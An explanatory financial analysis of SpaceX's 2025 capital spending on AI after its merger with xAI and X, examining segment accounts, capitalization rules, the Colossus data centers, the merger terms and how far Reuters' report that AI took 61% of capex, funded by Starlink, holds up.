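# SpaceX's capital spending on AI in 2025 and how it was paid for

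## SpaceX's three businesses and the accounting terms behind the figure

Reuters reported in *At SpaceX, AI is burning the cash that Starlink earns* (April 2026) that artificial intelligence accounted for 61% of SpaceX's $20.74 billion of capital spending in 2025. According to Reuters, the company's rocket and satellite businesses were paying for the AI spending, mainly Starlink, its satellite internet business.

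Anyone can check the 61% share of spending by dividing one line of the accounts by another. It is harder to establish whether Starlink supplied the money, because a company pools its cash. At best, an outsider can compare what each business earned with what it spent, and see how much lenders and investors put in. Both claims also depend on which companies the name "SpaceX" covers and on how its accountants classify costs.

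### The companies

SpaceX is an American rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. Its aim was to colonize Mars one day, according to Axios's *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Its main rocket is the Falcon 9, whose first stage lands and flies again. A much larger successor, Starship, was still in development in 2025. Of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches that year, 43 were for customers, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The other 122 carried satellites for Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites in low orbit that sells internet access to households, airlines, shipping companies and governments. Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, as Gulf News reported in *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*.

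xAI is Musk's AI developer. It began work in March 2023, makes the Grok family of language models, and runs two clusters of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. X is the social network that used to be Twitter; Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it the following July.

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026. Both deals were share exchanges between companies Musk already controlled. SpaceX did not own xAI or X in 2025, and they appear in its figures for that year only because it later revised its past accounts as if it had owned them all along.

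SpaceX now reports its results in three segments. The Space segment sells launches and spacecraft work to outside customers, including NASA. The Connectivity segment is mostly Starlink. The AI segment contains xAI and X. By October 2026 the company was calling the AI segment "Super Intelligence", as Bloomberg noted in *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

### One server purchase through the accounts

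Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 6% interest and spends all of it on servers on 1 January. That payment is capital spending, or capex, which is cash paid for assets meant to last several years.

Although the money has gone, the company does not yet record a $100 million cost. It spreads the price over the years for which it expects to use the servers. If that is five years, it charges $20 million to each of them, and this yearly charge is depreciation. The number rests on a forecast. Had the company assumed six years, the charge would have been $16.7 million and its reported profit $3.3 million higher, with exactly the same cash in the bank. (SpaceX assumes five to six years for its own servers.)

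In the first year the servers bring in $40 million in revenue. Electricity, repairs and wages cost $15 million in cash, and the company also pays its engineers $2 million in shares. Operating income is revenue minus operating costs, including depreciation, before interest and tax. With depreciation of $20 million, it is 40 − 15 − 2 − 20, or $3 million.

The company's adjusted EBITDA is much higher than its operating income. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Amortization is depreciation for things without a physical form, such as a brand. The company starts with its $3 million of operating income and adds back the $20 million of depreciation and the $2 million of share-based pay, since neither took any cash out of the business that year. The result is $25 million. SpaceX also adds back restructuring charges, such as settlements with laid-off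 staff, and impairment, which is a write-down of an asset that has lost its value. Adjusted EBITDA is only a rough guide to the cash a business earns before capital spending. For example, settlements with former staff are paid in cash, and customers do not always pay in the year the company books the sale.

Operating cash flow is the cash from running the business, counted when it is received or paid, before capital spending and before raising or repaying capital. It is measured after interest, so if every customer pays on time and no tax is due, the company has 40 − 15 − 6, or $19 million. Advance payments raise the figure before the company records any revenue from them, and some of SpaceX's launch and airline customers pay up front.

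Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, which here is $19 million − $100 million, or −$81 million. The loan counts as financing, so it is not part of operating cash flow or capital spending, but the company could not have bought the servers without it. In the second year, the company has nothing new to buy, so free cash flow rises to $19 million while operating income and adjusted EBITDA stay the same.

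Over the servers' five-year life, adjusted EBITDA totals $125 million and operating income totals $15 million. The business would look good on adjusted EBITDA alone, but free cash flow totals minus $5 million, so the company cannot quite repay the loan.

### The 2025 results by segment

SpaceX's own figures for 2025, in millions of dollars, were these:

| Segment | Revenue | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA |
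|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | 4,086 | −657 | 653 |
| Connectivity | 11,387 | 4,423 | 7,168 |
| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 | −1,237 |
| Whole company | 18,674 | −2,589 | 6,584 |

Connectivity was the only segment with an operating profit, and its adjusted EBITDA was larger than the whole company's. It also brought in 61% of revenue, which matches AI's 61% share of capital spending only by coincidence. Connectivity was therefore the part of the combined business most likely to have had money to spare in 2025, which supports the Starlink claim.

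Reuters cited Starlink's operating income of $4.42 billion, but operating income is not a measure of how much cash Starlink had to spare. SpaceX calculates it after subtracting $2.4 billion of depreciation on equipment it had mostly paid for in earlier years, so the figure understates the cash that Connectivity earned. It also leaves out most of the cost of the satellites that SpaceX built and launched in 2025, and so overstates the cash left for other spending. SpaceX publishes operating income, adjusted EBITDA and capital spending for each segment, but operating cash flow only for the company as a whole. Any figure for the cash that Starlink earns is therefore an estimate.

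Well over half of the AI segment's revenue in 2025 came from the social network X. Of the segment's $3,201 million in revenue, $1,844 million was from advertising on X. The remaining $1,357 million came from subscriptions to X and Grok, licensing X's data, and selling developers access to Grok.

Some of the AI segment's loss also comes from Musk's purchase of Twitter. The segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its adjusted loss of $1.2 billion excludes $3,568 million of depreciation and amortization, $1,063 million of share-based pay and $487 million of restructuring charges. The restructuring charges were mainly for settlements with employees who lost their jobs after the purchase. Amortization across SpaceX was $786 million, nearly all of it on assets such as Twitter's brand, user base and relationships with advertisers. The restructuring charges and amortization together equal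 about a fifth of the segment's operating loss, and neither resulted from xAI's purchases of servers.

Interest, however, is not included in any of the three rows. SpaceX does not divide its $1.9 billion interest charge for 2025 among the segments, so AI's loss leaves out the interest on AI's borrowing. Interest is also the largest reason the company's net loss of $4.9 billion was so much bigger than its operating loss.

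### What each segment counts as capital spending

A company capitalizes a cost when it records the cost as an asset and depreciates it over time, as with the servers, and expenses a cost when it charges the full amount against the current year's profit. Only capitalized costs count as capital spending, so the 61% depends on which costs SpaceX capitalizes, and that differs for rockets, satellites and computers.

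In Connectivity, capital spending means satellites and ground equipment. When a Falcon 9 carries Starlink satellites, the Space segment books no sale. SpaceX instead adds the launch cost, including a share of the wear on the rocket, to the cost of the satellites, and Connectivity depreciates the total. The dishes that customers put on their roofs are not capital spending, because SpaceX holds them as inventory and expenses them when it sells them.

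Starlink's adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion overstates how much Starlink can contribute to AI spending, because the figure excludes the cost of building and launching the network. That cost recurs, since SpaceX gives its broadband satellites a useful life of five years and its first generation of satellites for mobile phones only three. If Starlink stopped buying satellites, it would appear to have plenty of cash for a while, but it would eventually have no network. The assumed lifetimes also affect reported profit, and changing the average by one year would have shifted operating income in 2025 by about $480 million.

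Space passes on the cost of Starlink launches without adding a profit margin. If it charged Starlink what it charges outside customers, Space would presumably report better results and Connectivity somewhat worse ones, but the company as a whole would have the same cash.

In the AI segment, capital spending covers servers and networking equipment, the data centers that house them, and their power and cooling. The buildings' infrastructure has a useful life of 20 to 25 years, compared with five or six for the servers. SpaceX expenses the work of training Grok, the researchers' pay and the computing capacity it rents from cloud providers, rather than capitalizing them. Renting a processor may serve the same purpose as buying one, but only the purchase counts toward the 61%. Within the segment's research costs, spending on cloud computing and infrastructure rose by $1.4 billion in 2025.

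The Space segment capitalizes some of its rocket costs and expenses others. Falcon's boosters, engines and nose cones fly many times, so SpaceX capitalizes them and depreciates them by the flight, assuming between 5 and 25 flights each. The second stage is lost on every mission, so SpaceX treats it as an ordinary running cost. For Starship, the company capitalizes the launch sites, which drove the growth in the segment's capital spending in 2025. It expenses most of the cost of the rocket as research and development, because Starship was not yet in service. The segment spent $3.0 billion on research and development, nearly all of it on Starship. Without that spending, it would have made a comfortable operating profit instead of a loss.

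SpaceX made two very large investments in 2025, and it counted most of one as capital spending and most of the other as research. If it had capitalized all of that $3.0 billion of research, total capital spending would have been about $23.7 billion, and AI's $12.7 billion would have been 54% of it instead of 61%. This adjustment is somewhat too large, because the research figure includes some share-based pay and depreciation, which are not cash. It also leaves out AI's rented computing, which would raise AI's share. AI accounts for more than half either way, but the exact share depends partly on how SpaceX classified its spending.

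SpaceX expects to start capitalizing most of Starship's costs once the rocket is in commercial use, which it describes as the delivery of payload to orbit. Gulf News reports that Starship's first orbital flight has since delivered 26 Starlink satellites, but KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reported on 20 October 2026 that the rocket had yet to enter commercial service. After the accounting change, SpaceX will assign the cost of each flight to the segment whose payload is on board. For now that is mostly Connectivity, but if SpaceX goes ahead with its plan to put data centers in orbit, part of its rocket spending will become capital spending on AI.

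## 2023 to 2025: what the AI money bought

The AI segment's capital spending up to the end of 2025 went into data centers on the ground, and nearly all of it came in the last two years. In its prospectus, SpaceX divides its capital spending like this, in millions of dollars:

| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | 1,497 | 2,032 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity | 2,455 | 3,498 | 4,178 |
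| AI | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 |
| Whole company | 4,415 | 11,163 | 20,737 |
| AI's share | 10% | 50% | 61% |

In 2023, more than half of SpaceX's capital spending went to satellites and ground equipment. The $463 million counted as AI spending that year includes whatever X spent on its own equipment, and xAI existed for only part of the year. AI spending rose twelvefold in 2024, to half of the total. Its share rose 40 percentage points that year and another 11 in 2025, to the 61% that Reuters reported.

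Space and Connectivity together doubled their capital spending, from $4.0 billion in 2023 to $8.0 billion in 2025, while AI overtook them. SpaceX and xAI were still separate companies with separate budgets, which helps explain why spending could rise in all three areas. In 2025, Space spent 89% more than in 2024, and Connectivity spent 19% more. AI accounted for $7.1 billion of that year's $9.6 billion increase in total capital spending.

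### Three quarters of it in six months

The yearly figures hide how unevenly the AI money went out. The prospectus covers the first quarter of 2025, and SpaceX (2026) published the second quarter in its results release of August 2026. Subtracting both from the full year leaves the second half (again in millions of dollars):

| Segment | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
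|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | 759 | 946 | 2,127 |
| Connectivity | 814 | 1,130 | 2,234 |
| AI | 2,567 | 749 | 9,411 |
| Whole company | 4,140 | 2,825 | 13,772 |
| AI's share | 62% | 27% | 68% |

AI capital spending fell to $749 million in the second quarter, less than a third of the first quarter's figure. The $749 million is correct, since AI's first-half total in the same release, $3,316 million, is exactly the sum of the two quarters. AI had the lowest capital spending of the three segments in the second quarter, and Connectivity had the highest.

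AI capital spending jumped in the third quarter of 2025 and stayed at roughly the same level in the fourth. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) put the segment's capital spending at $16,444 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *SpaceX AI growth puts Nvidia and CoreWeave stocks in focus* reported that this was 245.5% more than a year earlier. Dividing $16,444 million by 3.455 gives about $4.76 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which leaves about $4.65 billion of the second-half total for the fourth.

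The reason for the low spending in the spring quarter is less clear. xAI may have been between two phases of building, or payments may have fallen outside the quarter, since a company can pay for servers months before or after delivery. Either way, the low quarter makes the yearly total a poor guide to how fast xAI was spending by December. AI spending ran at an annual rate of $6.6 billion in the first half of the year and nearly $19 billion in the second.

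### Colossus and Colossus II

A training cluster is a large group of processors wired together closely enough to work on a single AI model at once. xAI built its first large one, Colossus, in 2024. It installed about 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a model launched in 2022, in the shell of an existing factory. According to SpaceX, the cluster provided about 130 megawatts of computing power and took 122 days to bring online.

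Colossus II came next, with newer Nvidia processors. Its first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of power, and took 91 days to build. xAI then added a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, a later model, with 220 megawatts. That took only 64 days because the facility already existed. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, it expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts, roughly doubling Colossus II.

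These figures work out to 1.3 kilowatts per processor for the H100 cluster, 1.9 for the GB200 cluster and 2.0 for the GB300 cluster. Each new generation therefore requires more spending per processor on electrical equipment and cooling.

SpaceX compares its building times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for building on empty land, but xAI started Colossus with an existing factory. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the company's speed advantage, though even a generous allowance for the factory would leave a large gap between the four months Colossus took and the two-year benchmark.

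SpaceX also calls itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" here should mean that all the processors can work on the same job. But the gigawatt in the prospectus is the total that Colossus and Colossus II provided in March 2026, and the three clusters described above account for only 560 megawatts of it. The other 440 or so must have come from other processors at the two facilities. The total is good evidence of how much hardware the company had installed, but weaker evidence that all of it worked as one machine.

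### Measuring computing capacity in gigawatts

SpaceX measures its computing capacity as "nameplate compute draw", the number of graphics processors installed in its data centers at the end of a period multiplied by their "all-in" power draw. For the first Colossus cluster, that would be 100,000 processors at 1.3 kilowatts each, or 130 megawatts. An H100 processor alone draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, so the all-in figure evidently includes other parts of the server.

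The measure excludes cooling, lighting, security systems and the power lost in distribution, so a data center running at full load needs more electricity than its nameplate draw. But it counts idle processors the same as busy ones. It also doesn't reflect how much computing a chip does per watt. If newer chips do more with the same power, the company's computing capacity grew faster than its nameplate draw.

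Nameplate compute draw rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later. In June 2025 it was 0.4, according to SpaceX's release (the company had to correct a typing error in the version it first gave the regulator). About a fifth of the year's new capacity therefore arrived in the first half, compared with about a quarter of the cash spending. The capacity figures are rounded to a tenth of a gigawatt, so this match is weak evidence, but it suggests that the surge in spending after June paid for machines that were actually being installed.

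### Power from the site

xAI generated its own electricity rather than wait for the local utility to extend the grid, as a data center of this size normally would. SpaceX says that Colossus and Colossus II came online "almost entirely" on power equipment that the company designed, built and deployed itself, with large batteries called Megapacks to steady the supply. It expects a dedicated natural gas plant to provide most of Colossus II's power in future, supplemented by extra grid capacity that it is paying local utilities to build.

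The company presents on-site power as one of its main advantages over rivals, and the building times make that plausible. Residents of the surrounding neighborhoods, which already had poor air, complained for months about the gas turbines. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running dozens of turbines at Colossus without air pollution permits. xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and that it was complying with the law. In July the county health department granted it a permit for 15 of them.

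In the prospectus, SpaceX promises its neighbors that it will cut its use of the grid when the community needs the power, and that it will pay for all the new power lines and network upgrades its data centers require, so that ordinary households do not have to. These promises concern people's bills and do not address the objection to the turbines, which was about air pollution.

SpaceX counts the equipment that supplies the power as capital spending, but it counts the cost of generating electricity to train Grok as a research expense, along with rented computing and depreciation on the data centers. The AI segment's research and development costs rose from $1,176 million in 2024 to $5,064 million in 2025, so the cost of running and renting computers rose steeply along with the cost of buying them.

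### More equipment than the cash paid for

Servers and networking equipment on SpaceX's books rose by $15.8 billion in 2025, from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion. The AI segment's capital spending for the year was lower, at $12.7 billion, even though it also covered buildings, power and cooling.

Most of the gap comes from equipment the company had received but not yet paid for. If a supplier delivers $1 billion of servers in December and the bill is due in February, the company owns the servers at the end of the year, so its balance sheet includes them and a $1 billion debt to the supplier. The purchase counts as capital spending only when the company pays in February.

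Unpaid equipment of this kind rose from $2.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $7.1 billion at the end of 2025. Adding the $4.6 billion increase to the $20.7 billion the company paid in 2025 gives about $25.3 billion of long-lived assets delivered that year. Adding the full $7.1 billion would overstate the total, because some of the cash paid in 2025 settled the $2.5 billion left over from 2024.

The effect on the 61% figure depends on which segment had the unpaid bills. AI's share of what the company acquired was 68% if all of the extra $4.6 billion was for AI, and 50% if none of it was. The higher end seems much more likely. SpaceX builds its own rockets and satellites and pays for them gradually in wages and parts, whereas xAI was buying finished processors by the hundred thousand, and three quarters of its cash spending for the year came after June. The cash figure therefore probably understates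 AI's share of what the company acquired in 2025.

Later figures give this some support. SpaceX's total debts to suppliers, which also include ordinary bills, fell from $11.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $8.2 billion six months later, according to SpaceX's release. The company appears to have been paying off equipment from 2025. If so, part of its capital spending in early 2026 was in substance for the 2025 build.

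Along with xAI's lenders, its equipment suppliers financed some of the AI spending in 2025, because delivering equipment before collecting payment is a form of lending, even if it lasts only a few months.

A company can also get servers without capital spending by leasing them. Under a finance lease, it uses equipment for most of the equipment's life and pays in installments, much as it would repay a loan. The equipment appears among the company's assets, but repayments of the amount borrowed count as financing rather than capital spending. SpaceX had $1.26 billion of such assets at the end of 2025. Some may be unrelated to AI, and the total is small compared with the unpaid bills.

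### How much went on buildings

If AI accounted for all the extra equipment not yet paid for, the AI assets acquired in 2025 totaled about $17.3 billion. Servers and networking equipment increased by $15.8 billion, so a rough estimate for buildings, power and cooling is about $1.5 billion.

That subtraction is crude because it ignores leased servers, retired machines, and networking equipment outside the AI segment. It can be compared with an estimate based on construction cost per megawatt. SpaceX says publicly only that construction at Colossus II cost "considerably" less per megawatt than industry benchmarks. According to PitchBook's research note *2026年二季度SpaceX更新* (2026), a since-deleted passage in an earlier, confidential version of SpaceX's filing put the cost at $2.7 million per megawatt, against a benchmark of $12.3 million. At $2.7 million per megawatt, construction of the half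 gigawatt of capacity that xAI added in 2025 would have cost about $1.35 billion.

Both estimates suggest that about nine tenths of the money went on computers and the equipment connecting them, though they may be close only by luck.

PitchBook's estimate of the payback period therefore looks doubtful. It inferred from the $2.7 million per megawatt that renting out the capacity could pay back the capital spending in under two months, which can only be true of the building. Cash spending on AI in 2025 was about $25 million for each megawatt added, roughly nine times as much, and including the unpaid equipment would raise that figure. The payback period would lengthen in proportion, even before counting the cost of running the machines. Cheap construction helped xAI, but construction was the smaller part of the total cost.

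### Depreciation catches up

Most of the money went on servers, which have short useful lives, so the spending soon began to reduce reported profit. The AI segment's depreciation and amortization rose from $1.7 billion in 2024 to $3.6 billion in 2025. eToro's *SpaceX Information Leaflet* (2026), a summary for retail investors, gives 2025 figures of $2.4 billion for Connectivity and $0.8 billion for Space. AI's charge was therefore larger than the other two segments' combined in 2025, after being smaller in 2024.

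The cost of the computers was growing even faster than this. Nearly $0.8 billion of AI's charge in 2025 was amortization from Musk's purchase of Twitter. If that part was about the same in 2024, which is likely but not certain, depreciation on equipment tripled, from about $0.9 billion that year to about $2.8 billion in 2025.

The 2025 accounts also included less than a full year of depreciation on most of the equipment. Depreciation starts when a machine goes into service, so servers that xAI switched on in November added only a month or two of charges to 2025. Spread over five or six years, $22.7 billion of servers and networking equipment costs between $3.8 billion and $4.5 billion a year. At the end of December, the company could therefore expect its yearly depreciation to rise by at least $1 billion, even if it bought no more chips.

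The AI segment's depreciation and amortization lagged its cash spending. It was $773 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $811 million in the second, then averaged about $990 million a quarter in the second half, when cash spending was more than four times as high. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached $1,493 million, and SpaceX named processor depreciation as one of the main reasons the segment's operating loss had grown to $2.5 billion, from $0.9 billion a year earlier.

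## February to April 2026: the merger with xAI and the report of 61%

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and then revised its accounts for the previous three years. The 61% figure that Reuters reported in April depended on both the purchase and the revision.

### The terms

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, making it the largest acquisition on record, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and some xAI executives could take $75.46 per share in cash instead. Dividing the cash price by the exchange ratio gives about $527 for a SpaceX share.

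SpaceX says in its prospectus that it issued 443.4 million shares to xAI's owners (before a five-for-one share split in May) and paid them $2.9 billion in cash. At $527 each, the shares were worth about $234 billion. Together, the shares and cash come to about $13 billion less than the headline price. The difference is probably share awards held by xAI's staff, which valuations usually include. Cash made up just over 1% of the price, and SpaceX paid it in 2026, so the purchase added nothing to capital spending in 2025.

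xAI did not dissolve into SpaceX. It became a wholly owned subsidiary through what lawyers call a triangular merger. In Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* (2026), Simon, a lawyer, explains that under this structure a buyer does not necessarily take on the target's past liabilities. That may protect SpaceX in court, but it makes no difference to the accounts, which add a subsidiary's debts and losses to the parent's.

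### Why merge?

Musk said the point of the merger was to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is constant. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, quote his estimate that space would be the cheapest place to run AI "within 2 to 3 years". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told them he would be surprised if data centers moved from land to low orbit. The AI spending in 2025 all went into data centers on the ground, so orbital computing can't explain it.

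*AI in the sky* (2026), an article published three days after the deal, suggested that Musk might want the merger so that SpaceX could subsidize xAI. xAI was reportedly burning nearly $1 billion a month, while SpaceX had reportedly earned about $8 billion in 2025 before depreciation and amortization. The prospectus later roughly confirmed both figures. The Space and Connectivity segments had combined adjusted EBITDA of $7.8 billion. The AI segment's adjusted loss and capital spending totaled $14.0 billion, or nearly $1.2 billion a month before interest, so xAI's position was if anything a little worse than reported.

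Other observers also saw the merger as a rescue. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX's strong position with xAI's debts and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The merger gave xAI a source of money from February 2026 onward, but that is not evidence that SpaceX had been paying xAI's bills in 2025.

### One owner on both sides

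Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so SpaceX's other shareholders had reason to worry about the price. If SpaceX was really worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1,150 billion. SpaceX's existing shareholders, who received 80% of it, would hold $920 billion, having given up $80 billion to xAI's shareholders. Musk would have lost on his SpaceX shares but gained on his xAI shares, while investors who owned only SpaceX would have had no gain to offset their loss.

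Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) called the headline valuations "essentially, made up", because Musk controlled the shareholders who set them and many were his friends. It also cited an xAI investor who had told the Financial Times that both sides had won but xAI's shareholders had won more.

The exchange ratio is some evidence to the contrary. Reuters reported that investors had previously valued SpaceX at $800 billion and xAI at $230 billion. At those prices xAI's owners would have received 22% of the combined company, but they got 20%, so the terms were slightly better for SpaceX's shareholders than the earlier valuations implied. This evidence is weak if the earlier valuations were no more independent than the later ones.

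The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, explains that if both companies were public, the merger would normally involve a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, an opinion on whether the price was fair, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure. Someone would probably also sue, as Tesla shareholders did after Tesla bought Musk's solar company SolarCity in 2016. Because SpaceX and xAI were both private, Musk could in effect set their relative values, close the deal and tell investors afterwards.

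The choice of state law may also have made a lawsuit harder to win. Courts in Delaware, which SpaceX left for Texas in 2024, often examine both the price and the process when a controlling owner has a conflict of interest. To carry out the merger, Musk's side set up two companies in Nevada, where directors are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. The D&O Diary says Nevada's standard matters only if key approvals went through those companies.

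SpaceX's lawyers knew about the conflict. Robert Little, who co-led the deal for Gibson Dunn (2026), said his team had to "tackle related party transaction issues". His remark doesn't show whether anyone independent of Musk checked the price. In June, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, that SpaceX had left key details of the acquisition out of its prospectus. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) gives the departure of xAI's co-founders as an example.

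The disputed price of xAI has no effect on the 61% figure. SpaceX would have reported the same share if it had valued xAI at $25 billion.

### How SpaceX recast its accounts

When a company buys an unrelated business, it includes that business's results only from the day of the purchase. It records the identifiable assets at their current values and anything it paid above that as an asset called goodwill. Under those rules, SpaceX's accounts for 2025 would have excluded xAI, and AI's share of its capital spending would have been zero.

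When one owner already controls both companies in a merger, American accounting rules treat the deal as a rearrangement of that owner's existing property. The buyer therefore has to restate its past accounts as if the companies had been combined for as long as they were under the same control.

SpaceX first had to establish that Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the three years in its accounts. It defined control as holding a majority of the votes in each company, which is not the same as owning most of the shares. In May 2026, for instance, he held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes with about half of its shares, counting unvested awards, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX did not include Tesla in the recast accounts. Musk runs Tesla too, but he owns only about 20% of it. The $506 million of Megapacks that xAI bought from Tesla in 2025 therefore still counts as a purchase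 from another company.

SpaceX then added the three companies' accounts together line by line, starting in 2023. The figures include X for all three years and xAI from March 2023, when it began operating. SpaceX kept everything at the value already on each company's books, so the merger created no new goodwill and its price does not affect the spending figures.

Next, SpaceX removed all dealings between the three companies from the combined accounts. If SpaceX had paid X $1 million for advertising, X's revenue and SpaceX's cost would both disappear. A loan from SpaceX to xAI would disappear too, since a company can't owe money to itself. This is standard bookkeeping, but it makes it hard to tell who paid for xAI's servers, because the combined accounts don't show money passing from SpaceX to xAI. SpaceX did not publish separate accounts for xAI and X, on the grounds that the combined accounts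 already covered them.

SpaceX began reporting Space, Connectivity and AI as its three segments in the first quarter of 2026, and regrouped its results for earlier years to match. The "AI segment" of 2025 is therefore a category that SpaceX created after the year ended.

Adding the Space and Connectivity segments together gives a good approximation of SpaceX as it actually was in 2025. It is not exact, because the combined accounts leave out SpaceX's dealings with xAI and X. In millions of dollars, the comparison looks like this:

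| 2025 | Space and Connectivity only | Recast, with xAI and X |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 15,473 | 18,674 |
| Operating income | 3,766 | −2,589 |
| Capital spending | 8,010 | 20,737 |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 52% | 111% |

The recast changed SpaceX's reported result from a profit to a loss, and its spending on long-lived assets from about half of revenue to more than all of it. SpaceX's tax accounts still include a forecast made for SpaceX as a separate company, before the mergers. At the end of 2024, it expected to use $659 million of research tax credits in 2025.

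The recast is legitimate, and for some purposes the recast figures are clearly better. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 was also buying xAI, and needed to know what the whole business had been spending. Without the recast, capital spending would have appeared to jump in February 2026 just because xAI had joined the company. But the recast figures are a poor guide to what SpaceX's management chose to do in 2025. SpaceX spent $8.0 billion that year on rockets, satellites and the facilities for them, while xAI, then a separate company with its own shareholders and lenders, spent $12.7 billion on AI.

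### What Reuters reported

Reuters published its article on 24 April 2026, nearly four weeks before the prospectus became public. It relied on excerpts from SpaceX's still-confidential registration for the share sale. Besides the 61%, Reuters reported that the AI division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, that Starlink's operating income had doubled to $4.42 billion, and that capital spending had exceeded revenue by about $2 billion.

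All of these figures agree with the public filing. AI's $12,727 million was 61.4% of the $20,737 million total, and capital spending exceeded revenue by $2,063 million. Starlink's operating income slightly more than doubled, rising 120%. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, dated its approval of the recast 7 May, two weeks after the article came out, but the main numbers evidently didn't change in between.

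SpaceX's total capital spending rose 86% in 2025, from $11,163 million to $20,737 million. Reuters wrote incorrectly that it "more than doubled". AI's capital spending did more than double, from $5,633 million, so Reuters most likely applied AI's growth to the whole company. The excerpts could also have given a different total for 2024, but it would have had to be at least $790 million lower than the published one.

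A bigger problem is that the Reuters article referred to "the consolidated company's" capital spending without mentioning that SpaceX had bought xAI only in February 2026. A reader could easily conclude that SpaceX had spent $12.7 billion on AI during 2025.

The omission also affects Reuters' account of the funding. Reuters contrasted SpaceX with Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large operating cash flows, and wrote that SpaceX was "bankrolling its push with revenue from rockets and satellites". It added that Starlink's profits had "emboldened Musk to remake SpaceX as an AI-first company". This is a reasonable explanation of the decision to merge, but not of the 2025 spending, which xAI had already done as a separate company. Determining whether any of that money came from Starlink requires the cash flow and debt figures that SpaceX published in May.

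The two analysts in the article focused more on the future. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, said investors would want to see how the business model evolved with this financing and whether SpaceX could make large-scale computing profitable. She compared the company to "a super-sized startup". That description fits the recast accounts better than the business SpaceX ran in 2025, which had an operating profit of nearly $3.8 billion.

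Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, thought the financial burden would be manageable if AI revenue grew as fast as management was implying. He saw much more risk if Starlink's subscriber growth slowed or AI spending kept outpacing AI revenue. He also said SpaceX's finances still looked more like those of a rocket and satellite company than of the AI giant it wanted to become. That was true of revenue, 83% of which came from Space and Connectivity, but by SpaceX's recast figures most of its capital spending already went to AI.

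Reuters cited SpaceX's option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for about $60 billion as another uncertainty. It expected that SpaceX might need to raise more money within a few years of its share sale if capital spending kept growing faster than revenue. That is slightly at odds with the headline, *At SpaceX, AI is burning the cash that Starlink earns*, because SpaceX would need new investors less if Starlink's cash were enough to pay for the AI spending.

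### Other ways to count AI's share

Capital spending is only one measure of what a company puts into AI. Changing the definition gives these results for 2025, in millions of dollars:

| What counts as spending | AI | Whole company | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital spending, without xAI and X | 0 | 8,010 | 0% |
| Capital spending, recast | 12,727 | 20,737 | 61% |
| Capital spending and research expense | 17,791 | 29,380 | 61% |
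| The same, minus estimated depreciation on AI processors | 15,797 | 27,386 | 58% |
| Capital spending and operating costs, minus depreciation and share-based pay | 17,165 | 32,827 | 52% |

Research expense includes most of Starship's cost and much of the cost of the computing capacity that xAI rents from cloud providers. AI accounted for 59% of the $8.6 billion total, so adding research to capital spending hardly changes AI's share.

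The sum counts some of the money twice, however, because AI's research expense includes depreciation on processors that are already in its capital spending. SpaceX reports that depreciation on computing equipment added $321 million to the segment's research expense in 2024, and that depreciation on AI processors added another $1,673 million in 2025, so about $2.0 billion of AI's 2025 research expense was probably depreciation. Subtracting it lowers AI's share to 58%. The true share may differ slightly, because Space's research expense also includes some depreciation, and research pay in all three segments includes shares as well as cash.

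The broadest measure in the table avoids this double counting. It adds each segment's capital spending to its operating costs, excluding depreciation, share-based pay, restructuring charges and impairment. It therefore counts rockets whether SpaceX treated them as assets or as research, and computing capacity whether xAI bought processors or rented from a cloud provider. AI still accounts for just over half of the total. But the measure also includes everyday running costs that few people would call investment, such as Starlink's customer dishes and X's payments to people who post on it, and it leaves out interest.

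In 2025, SpaceX capitalized $169 million of interest and received $118 million in product rebates, both of which it lists separately from capital spending. Including either one would change AI's share of capital spending by less than half a percentage point, whichever segment it belonged to.

AI accounts for more than half of spending by each of these measures once xAI is included. The share depends far more on which companies are counted than on which costs are, since leaving out xAI and X reduces it from 61% to zero.

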